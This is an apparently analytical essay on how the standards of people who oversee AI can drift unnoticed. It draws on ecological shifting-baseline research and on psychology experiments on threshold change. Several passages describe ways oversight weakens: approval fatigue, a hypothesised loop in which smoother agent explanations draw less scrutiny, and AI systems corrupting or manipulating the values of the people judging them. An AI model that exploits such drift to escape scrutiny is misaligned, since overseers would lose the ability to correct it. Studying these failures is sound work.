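# Shifting baselines in the human oversight of AI: when every reference point drifts together

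## Checking human overseers by comparing them with other people

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. According to *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, overseers should notice malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory decisions, and act on them.

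Day-to-day oversight mostly consists of rating, approving and writing rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reviewers rate a model's outputs and developers train the model further on those ratings. Users and staff approve or refuse the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Others write the principles and lists of permitted actions that developers train the model on. All of these people apply some standard of what is acceptable, whether they are rating an answer, allowing an agent to delete a folder or deciding that agents may send email unprompted. If that standard shifts, the oversight changes with it, even though the procedure looks the same.

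Drift is a gradual change in the standard by which a person or group judges. The change need not be for the worse, since a reviewer who has learned something also judges differently afterwards. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a gradual and often unnoticed shift from a baseline towards a state that people would not typically reach on their own. Ecologists describe a related pattern, shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation takes the conditions it first met as normal and so fails to see a long decline. Something similar could happen to the people who supervise AI. The usual way to check them is to compare them with other people, but that check is weaker if the other people have drifted too.

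### Why the work can move the standard

An overseer's standard can change without anyone intending it, because people partly find out what they want from a system by looking at what it produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a large language model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each name. The practitioners marked answers thumbs up or thumbs down and built automatic checks meant to match their marks. As they graded, they redefined some criteria and altered the overall set, and several realised they had to correct earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and it happened in sessions of at most forty minutes, on a task with almost nothing at stake.

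In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), evaluators wrote criteria from their own expertise, then added new ones about formatting and readability after seeing the outputs. The paper leaves open whether their standards had changed or they were only reacting to those particular texts. The difference is smaller for an overseer, because the texts they react to every day come from the system they are supposed to judge.

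Users of agents also have to approve one prompt after another, and many stop paying close attention, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue". They describe how this fatigue could affect training. A tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation is fluent, and the developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it. The next version then produces smoother explanations that are easier to skim, and overseers approve these after looking even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility that follows from how developers train models, and do not claim to have observed all of it.

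Hospital staff have described an early stage of something like this drift. In interviews for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), people who use AI to help plan radiation treatment for cancer patients described shortcuts creeping in. "It's so tempting to just accept!" one said. In routine cases, even sceptics thought it rational to trust the AI's plan and move faster. They were more vigilant in rare or complicated cases, and a senior clinician reported ignoring the AI's plan altogether for one kind of difficult case. Because these are self-reports, they are good evidence of how the change feels but weak evidence of how large it is.

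Most writing on failing oversight is about lost skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* is typical in arguing that people stay competent to supervise a system through practice, which the system has now taken over. But oversight can also fail because people's standards have moved. Someone who has lost the skill can no longer spot a careless treatment plan, though they would still find it unacceptable, while someone whose standard has moved notices the carelessness and no longer minds. Regular practice without the AI, which the article recommends, would help the first person but might do nothing for the second.

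Standards can also rise across a whole population of judges. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes on chatbot answers and concludes that voters in 2024 were more likely than comparable voters in 2023 to reject an answer of the same quality. People can therefore complain that a model "got worse" when it has not changed.

### Panels, rotation and stored judgements

An organisation needs a reference to tell whether its overseers have drifted, and the most readily available one is other people's judgement. A check that compares overseers with such a reference is a comparative safeguard. People who collect ratings already know the problem of drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data, and gives calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedies.

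The most direct comparison uses a reference panel, a group that the organisation keeps away from the AI system under supervision and that judges the same cases as the overseers. If the overseers have grown used to the system's habits, or its tone has won them over, their scores should diverge from the panel's. Comparing people with one another catches drift when they drift separately. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in eight batches. Their agreement over the whole set looked excellent, at 0.76 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. But it fell by more than 32 points across the batches, and two of the three showed long runs of labels consistent with working on autopilot. The fall in agreement revealed the problem only because the three did not drift in the same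 way.

Rotation uses new staff, rather than outsiders, as the comparison. The organisation periodically moves overseers to other work and compares their judgements with the first judgements of their replacements. This should catch habituation, because a newcomer may question a request that the veteran has been approving for months. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but to prevent fatigue and over-reliance. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, which tests attention more than values. Rotation works as a check on standards only if newcomers formed theirs elsewhere. The radiation-treatment study gives reason to doubt that they will have, since it suggests that the erosion probably affects newer staff who never built up much skill before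 the AI arrived.

A snapshot, finally, is a stored record of earlier judgements. Overseers judge some of the same cases again, and the organisation compares the new scores with the old. This is the most promising of these checks when everyone may have shifted, because it can reveal a change in the whole group, including the panel and the newcomers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used a small version, in which two annotators marked passages from research papers as annoying or not, then each relabelled 80 of their earlier items without being told. One kept 61 of the 80 labels and the other 67. The second annotator's share of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers also rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. Organisations seldom have the data for such a check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that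 in the more widely used sets of human feedback, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Even when old scores exist, people today have to decide what they meant.

### A team and a panel that rise together

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that handles its purchasing. A team of overseers rates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how acceptable it is for the agent to act without asking, such as when it reorders stock or switches to a cheaper supplier. Once a year, a panel that never works with the agent rates the same cases. Suppose the team's average is 30 in the first year and the panel's is 28, and by the fifth year they are 55 and 53. If the gap is two points every year, the company concludes each time that its overseers have not drifted, even though both averages have risen by 25 points.

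The team's standard has nevertheless moved by 25 points, and the gap doesn't show this because the panel moved by the same amount. Rotating in new staff may not help either, because recruits who join in the fifth year may arrive with a score of 54 after getting used to agents elsewhere. The first-year scores are still on file and do show the rise, but a manager can easily attribute the old 30 to the nervousness of people who had never worked with an agent. The manager may be right to discount it, since agents may have become more reliable in those five years, in which case 55 could be the better answer. The two rising scores are not enough to tell whether the team has learned something about the agents or merely got used to them.

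A panel that has never used the company's agent can still be exposed to AI. Exposure here means how far a person's judgement is open to AI influence, whether by direct use or through other people, texts and institutions. The company controls only the panel's contact with its own agent. The members may use other assistants at home, read text that AI systems wrote, and take advice from colleagues who do both. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe how this influence could spread. One person's habits change through repeated use of a chatbot, those habits enter ordinary conversation, and the group's sense of what needs checking shifts for everyone, including people who do not use AI. In their example, AI makes one member of a household more certain about politics, and that certainty lowers the others' standards of verification. They present these claims as conjectures in a framework for future research,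 so their work makes the route plausible but does not measure how much influence spreads this way.

The people used for comparison can also be exposed to the agent's influence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants long answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and let them research the claims online. One group also got research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even where the answers were wrong. A panel that reads the agent's justification before scoring a case therefore loses some of the independence that made it useful, however carefully the company chose its members.

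*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a similar case of shared drift in annotation, where raters' states may change during a session in correlated ways, so that they make similar errors. That drift would come from the conditions of the annotation work, whereas the purchasing team and its panel share a much broader influence, a culture in which agents have become ordinary.

### Where the worry comes from

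The idea that AI might corrupt the judgement of the people it serves goes back in AI safety writing at least to Wei Dai's 2018 post "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", which the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists among the main posts on the subject. Dai noted that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and suggested that human values might do the same. His first problem was that AI systems could corrupt human values unintentionally, by giving people power or novel choices faster than their moral development can keep up, or by producing, at people's own request, moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. His second problem was deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve someone else. He thought attack looked easier than defence, because a manipulator can check whether the target has accepted the new values, whereas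 a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion.

Dai also considered cutting a person off from all outside contact, including other people, since they might be passing on what other AIs wanted said. He rejected the idea as too harmful to the person's moral development. His concern about other people also applies to a reference panel, whose members can transmit influence as well as check it. He raised it seven years before companies had many agents to supervise. In the discussion below the post, Dai wrote that he seemed to be the first to publicise the parallel between human values and fragile machine-learning systems. Others replied that related worries had come up before in different terms, so the post is better described as the first clear statement of the parallel than as its origin.

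Later work describes this worry in terms of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) calls it performative target shift: what an AI system does may change the preferences by which people later judge it. For example, he suggests that widespread interaction with AI might move social norms "toward greater acceptance of AI agency". The purchasing example describes the same kind of change, though Großmann offers it as a possibility and gives no data. AI could also have the opposite effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems which developers train on a fixed set of values, or which keep adapting to a user's current preferences, could hold people to old values and slow moral change that would otherwise have happened.

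The closest published idea to the shifting baseline comes from the study of accidents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from research on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's O-ring seals for years. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable, until those who urged caution had to prove a launch unsafe to stop it. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of AI systems that laboratories deploy without catastrophe similarly widens the implicit safety baseline for the next. But their subject is how much risk an organisation will tolerate, and the *Challenger* managers could still compare their judgement with a stricter one. Engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against the launch the night before, and the managers overruled them, whereas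 in the purchasing example nobody is left to object.

Two web searches and two searches of research preprints found no work that applies shifting baseline syndrome to the standards of people who oversee AI. The You On AI Field Guide's *Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, a slight online reference, applies the idea only to the slow loss of workers' skills. An argument about standards therefore has to draw on several fields. Ecology has the best-studied cases of people losing sight of a baseline, and psychology and annotation research have the evidence on how judgement shifts. Explaining why a comparison can miss a shift that everyone shares is a measurement problem, and deciding whether such a shift is a mistake is a question for moral philosophy.

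## Shifting baseline syndrome: what ecologists found

The idea of a shifting baseline became well known through fisheries science. Fisheries scientists compare a fish stock's present size with an earlier size to judge its health and set targets for rebuilding it. In 1995 Daniel Pauly, a fisheries scientist, published a one-page paper called "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He argued that each generation of his colleagues takes as its baseline the stocks it found at the start of its career. By the time the next generation begins work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller size becomes the new baseline.

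Suppose, as an invented example, that a fish stock shrinks by a third during each of four successive scientists' careers. Each scientist, on retiring, can correctly report that a third of the fish have gone. By the end, only about a fifth of the original fish remain, yet nobody has reported a loss of more than a third, because none of the scientists knew how large the stock was when the previous one started. If the fourth scientist planned to restore the stock to what they considered normal, the plan would aim for about 30% of the original number.

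Pauly thought part of the remedy lay in old stories that his colleagues ignored. His example came from a fellow scientist's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because nobody would buy them. By the 1990s bluefin had vanished from much of that region. The grandfather's complaint was evidence of where the species used to live, but fisheries science had no accepted way to use it. Astronomers, by contrast, still use ancient records of comets, sunspots and exploding stars. Pauly repeated the comparison years later in *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, a discussion for the marine conservation group Oceana. He complained that many fisheries scientists will not consider past information because it does not come in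 the terms now in fashion.

Astronomers can check an ancient report of an eclipse by calculating when one must have been visible from the observer's city. Fisheries scientists have no equivalent check. Nobody can calculate how many tuna swam in the Kattegat in 1925, so the grandfather's story needs support from some other source.

Others had noticed parts of the pattern before Pauly named it. In *Design With Nature* (1969), the landscape architect Ian McHarg compared the modern landscape with the one ancient people had lived on. In the same year as Pauly's paper, the psychologists Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman published interviews with children in inner-city Houston. Many of the children understood what air pollution was but did not think Houston had a problem with it, although the city was among the most polluted in the United States. Kahn later called this environmental generational amnesia.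 The Houston children are in some ways a closer parallel to AI overseers than the fisheries scientists are, because they understood the concept of pollution but judged it against the only air they had ever breathed.

### Forgetting and never knowing

For more than a decade after 1995, conservationists invoked the syndrome more often than they tested for it. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues set out what a test would need and divided the syndrome into two forms. In generational amnesia, newcomers never learn what earlier people experienced. In personal amnesia, people forget their own earlier experience and believe things were always as they are now.

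They also distinguished both forms from change blindness and memory illusion, two other errors that can look the same in a survey. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same typology and defines its terms in more detail.

| | What happened in the environment | What people believe |
|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | It changed | Older people know of the change, while younger people take present conditions as normal |
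| Personal amnesia | It changed | People who lived through the change think conditions were always like this |
| Change blindness | It changed | People failed to notice the change, or noticed only part of it |
| Memory illusion | It did not change, or it changed in some other way | People remember a change that did not happen, or misremember its timing or size |

Generational amnesia and memory illusion can produce identical interview answers. Suppose old fishers say that the fish used to be bigger and young fishers say that they were not. The young fishers may never have learned about the big fish, which would be generational amnesia, or the old fishers may be exaggerating, which would be a memory illusion. More interviews will not settle the question without evidence of how big the fish were. Papworth and colleagues therefore required researchers to show from biological data that the environment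 changed, and that the changes people perceive agree with those data. Only then does a difference between old and young, or between experienced and inexperienced people, point to generational amnesia.

Personal amnesia is harder to detect, because the people who have it agree with everyone around them. To look for it, Papworth and colleagues asked 50 residents of a Yorkshire village to name the three most common birds at the time and the three most common 20 years earlier. Eighteen of them (36%) named the same three birds both times, although bird numbers had changed over the period. Personal amnesia would produce that answer, but so would never having paid much attention to birds, and the question cannot distinguish between the two. Eighteen people naming three birds each is also weak evidence for a general claim about memory.

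### Catches and beliefs

The most quoted evidence comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. Old fishers named about five times as many species, and about four times as many fishing sites, as young fishers did when asked what had once been plentiful and was now depleted. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large and valuable fish, on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs.

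Papworth and colleagues objected that such figures show a difference in experience, not perception. An old man who caught far more grouper was fishing in a sea that held far more grouper. He remembers his best day correctly, and so does the young man who caught two. The young fisher would have the syndrome only if he believed the sea had always been that empty. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues did report something like this, since few of the young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common. But the evidence for that finding is what the young fishers thought about the past, not the famous 25-fold difference.

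*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, a study from Arraial do Cabo on the coast of Brazil, comes closer to what Papworth and colleagues asked for. Among the older fishers who haul nets from the beach, 73% recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed that the same shark was naturally rare there. Over many years, species that the fishers had once ignored or used only as bait had also slowly become their main targets.

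Scientists have made the same kind of error. Researchers who compared catch records from the 1950s with recent surveys in the Gulf of Mexico estimated that the oceanic whitetip shark might have fallen to less than 1% of its earlier numbers. Scientists writing about the area's sharks had seemed unaware that the species was once common there. Even an independent count can be disputed, and other shark specialists have questioned the size of this decline. Their disagreement is about nets, hooks and catch rates, and better data could in principle settle it.

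### How common the pattern is

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the largest attempt to gather the evidence. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures of how people of different ages or levels of experience perceive their environment. In 55 measures, older people had the higher baseline, which means roughly that they remembered a better environment or reported more loss. Younger people had the higher baseline in 9, and 13 were unclear or conflicting. Excluding those 13, 86% of the measures fit the syndrome's prediction, compared with about half expected by chance. The pattern appeared in rich and poor countries and on several continents.

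This method is called vote counting because each measure counts equally, regardless of how many people were surveyed or how large the difference between generations was. Soga and Gaston chose it because the studies were too different to pool statistically. It can show that a direction is common but not how large the effect is, and the sizes reported in individual studies vary widely. In Alaska, the share of people who perceived worsening water quality and shrinking supply was over 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older ones, while other studies found almost no difference. The 86% also excludes the unclear cases. With those included, the older group has the higher baseline in 55 of 77 measures, or 71%.

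Soga and Gaston rated the quality of the studies as moderate, with an average score of 2.0 out of 5. About 16% of the studies justified their sample size, none compared respondents with those who declined, and only half controlled for any other factor, such as gender, that might explain an age difference. Publication bias may also have skewed the totals. In studies of natural resources, most of them about fisheries, 22 of 23 classifiable measures went in the expected direction. Soga and Gaston suggest that researchers in that field often set out to find an age effect and may not have published when they found none.

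A larger problem is that many of the measures don't quite measure a baseline. Soga and Gaston included both studies that asked people directly what they consider normal and studies that asked how much they think conditions have changed. They acknowledge that the second kind is more indirect. More than half of the 77 measures concern climate change, and most of those come from farmers and other people who live off the land. Someone aged 65 has had 40 more years to notice a change in the rains than someone aged 25, so the older person will usually report more change even if both are accurate. Papworth's objection to the grouper figures applies here too.

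The rules for including a study also did not require matching environmental data. Soga and Gaston could not work out how far memory illusions among older people had inflated the results, because most of the studies lacked precise information about past conditions. They think a strong effect is unlikely, since almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. That argument is reasonable, but it only establishes that there was some decline, which older people may still have overstated. All the studies also questioned people at a single point in time, so they cannot distinguish a population whose baseline is falling from one in which young and old have always differed by the same amount.

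The review gives good reason to think that older people in many places report more environmental loss than younger people do. Only some of the 73 studies could determine whether the younger people are wrong about the past.

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) used online questionnaires to ask 330 people about long-term changes in 10 species of British bird, then compared their answers with a large national dataset that tracked the same species over time. Older participants agreed with the data significantly better than younger ones did. On the whole, then, the older people were not imagining a richer past, which rules out the simplest version of the memory illusion. They were also more likely to see a greater need for conservation for three of the declining species. Older and younger participants therefore differed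 both in what they knew and in what they thought should happen, though the study did not follow anyone over time.

However, the ability to recognise particular birds by sight was more closely associated with an accurate picture of the trends than age was, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), which reported on the same research. Participants said they had this information from personal experience or from books. A young person who has learned about birds can therefore know more about their past than an older person who has not. This is encouraging for anyone trying to correct a baseline, provided accurate information about the past exists and somebody is interested enough to learn it.

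### People whose job is to set the baseline

In 2021 Jones, Turvey and Papworth published interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England, rather than members of the public, who don't set reserve targets. They asked each person to estimate the current and highest-ever numbers of six species, and to say what number to aim for. If the syndrome affected management, newer staff should have given lower figures for declining species.

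The interviews showed no significant effect of experience on perceptions of current, maximum or target abundance for any of the six species. A study of only 44 people could easily miss a real effect, so the researchers also calculated what a larger sample might have found. They concluded that any effect it detected would have been too small to matter much in practice. Views about which species deserved priority did vary with experience for some birds, and for one of the six the pattern suggested a baseline that was rising instead of falling. Jones and her co-authors concluded that the syndrome may be a smaller threat to conservation management than people had first thought.

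The result matters for AI oversight because these 44 people resemble overseers more closely than the fishers do. They apply a standard as part of their role, and others depend on it. One plausible explanation for the result is that bird managers inherit numbers with the job, so a newcomer can look up the national count instead of relying on childhood memories of the countryside. If so, they got their baseline largely from a shared external record.

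A less reassuring possibility is that the veterans' own idea of normal had slid down to present conditions. They would then have given the same figures as the newcomers, and the analysis would still have found no effect of experience. The interviews compared newer staff with veterans, which can reveal generational amnesia but not this kind of personal amnesia. Under one explanation the managers are right and under the other they are wrong, and comparing managers with one another cannot show which is true. Bird counts can, because they show the actual numbers. An organisation that finds no difference between its experienced AI overseers and its recruits faces the same ambiguity, but it may have nothing like a bird count to resolve it.

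### When conditions improve

Most research on shifting baselines comes from places where nature is in decline. Gao and colleagues studied Qunli New Town, in the Chinese city of Harbin, where nature declined and then recovered. The town replaced a mostly rural area in the 2000s. Developers cleared land, and restoration projects later created wetlands and other green space. According to official records, the number of fish species in the river there fell from 79 in the 1970s to 56 in 1990 and 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020 after the water became cleaner and the authorities restocked the river. Gao and colleagues took 2009 as the turning point for green space, water quality and fish species.

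Gao interviewed 42 local people, and the team then surveyed 1,018 others online. The survey had 14 questions about the state of the area before and after the land changed hands, and the researchers checked the answers against official records. They also asked each person when they first came to know the area, to give everyone a personal baseline year.

Most respondents judged the direction of change correctly on all three measures. The mistakes varied, but respondents generally tended to say that things had improved. This was correct for people who first knew the area after 2009. People who had known it earlier had lived through a decline before the recovery, and those who remembered only improvement had forgotten part of what they experienced, which Gao and colleagues count as personal amnesia. A few people had come to believe in a past that never existed. One electrician, aged 55, explained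 why the authorities had chosen the site for building: "This place was empty with no nature and no people living all along." The site had in fact held a large marsh, farmland, fishponds and several communities.

Recovery, like decline, can therefore distort a baseline, which fits the single species with a lifting baseline in the English interviews. Soga and Gaston likewise point out that baselines could in theory shift upwards, but they could not tell whether such shifts are rare or whether researchers have seldom looked for them. An upward shift can also do harm, because residents who think the river has only ever improved may see no reason to ask for the return of the 15 species still missing.

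Gao and colleagues also found that how long people had known the area predicted what they knew about it, but their age did not. In their model, someone who first encountered the area 20 years later than an otherwise similar neighbour would answer about 29% fewer of the questions correctly. In a settled fishing village, older people have usually known the area longer, so earlier studies could easily treat age as a stand-in for experience. But many residents of this city had recently arrived, and one 60-year-old newcomer told Gao that he did not yet know much about the place.

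People who had lived in the old town or frequently visited it knew significantly less about the present state of the new one. An 88-year-old retired engineer who had once worked at the pumping plant no longer went there because he had no reason to. He could be a reliable source on the old town but not on the new one.

People who relied on television, which is run by the state, also had less accurate knowledge of the area's past. One bank clerk repeated a television report that the river had never been seriously polluted in the 21st century, which Gao and colleagues mark as untrue. The television finding is only an association, since people who rely on television may differ in other ways, but it suggests a source of baselines that the fishing studies mostly leave out. Pauly describes people getting their baseline from what they happened to see first, whereas some people in Harbin seem to have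 gotten theirs from a broadcaster, which could have given thousands of others the same one.

The Harbin study also had difficulty with independent data. It used official documents as its measure of the truth, which Gao and colleagues describe as limited and relatively simple but the best they could obtain. Anyone who disagreed with the documents was counted as mistaken, even if the documents were wrong.

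### Fish stocks and standards of judgement

The generational form of the syndrome has a counterpart in AI oversight. Someone who joins a team of overseers after agents have become ordinary is in the position of Pauly's young scientist. If the team already lets an agent approve its own purchases up to a certain amount, the recruit takes that limit as normal and judges any later loosening against it. This can happen without the recruit becoming careless or tired, because they never knew a stricter practice.

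This changes what an organisation should expect from rotating its staff. Rotation relies on newcomers being the stricter judges, but ecologists usually find that experienced people have the higher baseline and newcomers accept more loss. In the same team, a veteran might have grown used to an agent's habits but still remember when every order needed a signature, while a recruit might question some of those habits without knowing that signatures were ever required. An organisation that replaced all its veterans to refresh its standards could lose the only people who remembered the old ones.

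The Harbin results suggest asking when each overseer first worked with such systems, and whether they did the job unaided before that, rather than sorting staff by age. They also point to a risk with reference panels, because people who stay away from a place remember its past condition but lose track of its current one. Similarly, panel members who have never used an agent may hold an older standard partly because they do not know what agents can now do reliably. The company would have to decide whether their stricter scores reflect a better baseline or an outdated one.

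The test that Papworth and colleagues set is much harder to transfer. It works in ecology because somebody can count the fish without asking the fishers. *Substantial loss of trawlable biomass and lack of recovery* draws on 51 years of surveys in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence in Canada, where scientists tow nets through the same waters every September. At least two generations of fisheries scientists have worked during that time, and their expectations may well have changed, but the recorded weights of the early hauls have not. Anyone who considers the whole series therefore has some protection against being misled by their own sense of what is normal.

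The overseers in the purchasing example have no equivalent of a fishing catch to measure. Their average score for letting the agent act without asking rose from 30 to 55. The company can count things such as the agent's orders, how many were wrong and how much money those lost, and these counts might show that the agent had improved. But the 30 recorded how much independence a group of people were prepared to allow in the first year, not a quantity that somebody else could measure. If a young fisher thinks a shark species is naturally rare, catch records can show that he is mistaken. If a young overseer thinks an agent naturally spends up to a thousand pounds without asking, the company's files can show that the limit used to be a hundred, but not which limit is right.

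Ecologists face a version of this difficulty too. The surveys in the Gulf of St Lawrence began after commercial fishing had already altered the sea, so their first year is a baseline only because someone started counting then. Coral reefs have changed over time with or without human interference, and what a reef "should" look like depends on how far back one looks. According to *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities*, setting a baseline seems to involve choices about the normal or desirable state of an ecosystem. Conservationists can use a count to find out how many fish there were in 1971, but they have to judge whether 1971 is the right year to restore, and their judgement might drift like anybody else's.

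An ecological baseline combines a fact about the past with a decision to treat that past as the norm, and nearly all the evidence concerns the fact. Soga and Gaston define the syndrome as a change in accepted norms, but many of the measures in their review record how much change people think has happened. The studies that came closest to measuring norms gave mixed results. English managers' experience made no significant difference to the bird numbers they wanted to aim for, but older members of the public saw more need to protect three declining bird species. Soga and Gaston also cite research that links lower baselines to weaker support for conservation. Ecology therefore offers better evidence that people lose track of past conditions than that they come to want less. Whether people come to want less matters more for oversight, and the stronger evidence that they do comes from psychological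 experiments on how standards move.

Ecologists can also usually tell the direction of the error. A young fisher who thinks the sea is full when the fish have gone is wrong, so the word "syndrome" fits. We can't infer from the fishers' case that the overseers' rising scores are also mistaken, because the agent may have earned the extra trust.

When nobody alive remembers the old conditions, ecologists turn to historical records such as trawl surveys. The closest equivalent most organisations could have is a snapshot of their overseers' earlier decisions. A weight in a survey logbook keeps its meaning for later readers if they know what net the crew used, but the meaning of a score of 30 for "acceptable" depends on what the people who gave it in the first year understood by the word.

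## How standards of judgement move without being noticed

Psychologists can observe a standard shifting in the laboratory, because they control what people see and can show them the same thing twice. In these experiments, the standard is a threshold, the point on a scale where a person's judgement changes from acceptable to unacceptable. People can move this threshold while believing it hasn't changed.

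### When bad cases become rare

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), Harvard students looked at 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The colours ran in small steps from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group the share of blue dots stayed at half, while for the other it fell in stages to 6%. The first group judged the last 200 dots just as they had judged the first 200. As blue dots became rare, the second group's idea of blue widened to include some purple dots that they had earlier said were not blue.

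The same thing happened with faces. The students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat, and when threatening faces became rare, they began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless.

In the last experiment, the one closest to AI oversight, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for scientific studies. Other people had already rated how acceptable each proposal was. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, describe it as a natural remedy for itching, and record their reactions when it made them itch. At first a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, and for some students that share then fell to about 4%. Those students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start. Levari and colleagues had only the earlier ratings to compare with, not objectively correct answers,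 so they could show that the students' standard had changed but not that it had become worse.

In one version of the dots experiment, the researchers told students at the outset that blue dots would become less common, but the students' idea of blue widened anyway. In another, they asked some students to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again, and promised others $10 each if they were among the five most consistent. The money reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. The instruction alone did not help, and on the researchers' statistical measure, students who received it shifted somewhat more than those who had no instruction. Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2018) that being aware of the problem is not enough to prevent it, and that nobody yet knew what would.

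The shift can also go the other way. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to half, students stopped calling some dots blue that they had called blue before. Reviewers of AI agents may shift in both directions too. If the developer removes an agent's worst behaviour, a reviewer may start to object to small things, such as a harmless reminder email that nobody requested, and report that the agent is no better. If more agents overstep their instructions, the reviewer may start to let the milder cases pass.

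A moving threshold is sometimes sensible. Gilbert's example, reported by Big Think, is an emergency room doctor who is busy with gunshot victims and rightly tells somebody with a broken arm to wait. Problems arise when people need a fixed threshold and wrongly assume they have one.

### Why the threshold moves

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge a case partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen and partly by how it ranks among the other cases. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer sees an agent's actions ranging in seriousness from 0 to 100, and half of them lie above 50. An action at 50 is halfway along the range and worse than half of the others, so the reviewer places it at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Now suppose that only 6% of the actions lie above 50. The same action is still halfway along the range, but it is worse than 94% of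 the others. If range and rank count equally, the reviewer now places it at (0.5 + 0.94) ÷ 2, or 0.72.

The action now looks much worse, although it has not changed. If the reviewer objects to anything rated above 0.5, and the actions are spread evenly within each half of the range, objections now start at a seriousness of about 35 instead of 50. The reviewer still objects to whatever looks worse than middling, so has no reason to notice a change.

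*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a later test of this explanation. In 2022 Levari made the rare category rarer but also more extreme, so that the ambiguous cases kept their relative position, and the shift shrank or disappeared. This supports the explanation and suggests that a few flagrant examples might help keep a reviewer's threshold steady.

The effect has limits. Albrecht and Spektor point to research in which people shifted their judgements of women's body size but not of men's, which a purely statistical mechanism would not predict. Ammalainen and Eppinger (2026) note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, do not seem susceptible. However, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that replicated the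 basic result with colours. It also reports that when 90% of the colours came from one category, people's sense of how similar the colours were changed, even though they had not been asked to categorise them. So the shift may affect how things look to people as well as which label they choose.

### When people learn whether they were right

Research on searching for rare things had long found the opposite. In one simulation of airport screening, people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. They became less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon, whereas Levari's students became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue.

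*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feedback explained the difference. It analysed the answers of 51 people who judged the colour of dots online, both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. Partway through each condition, the share of blue dots dropped from half to 10%. Without feedback, people's idea of blue widened, as in the 2018 experiments, but with feedback it narrowed. In both conditions, their threshold for calling a dot blue moved while their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed. An overseer could likewise keep seeing exactly what an agent does while their threshold for allowing it shifts.

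Lyu and colleagues suggest that people respond to whatever information they have. Without feedback, people can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and they may compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they can see that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying it.

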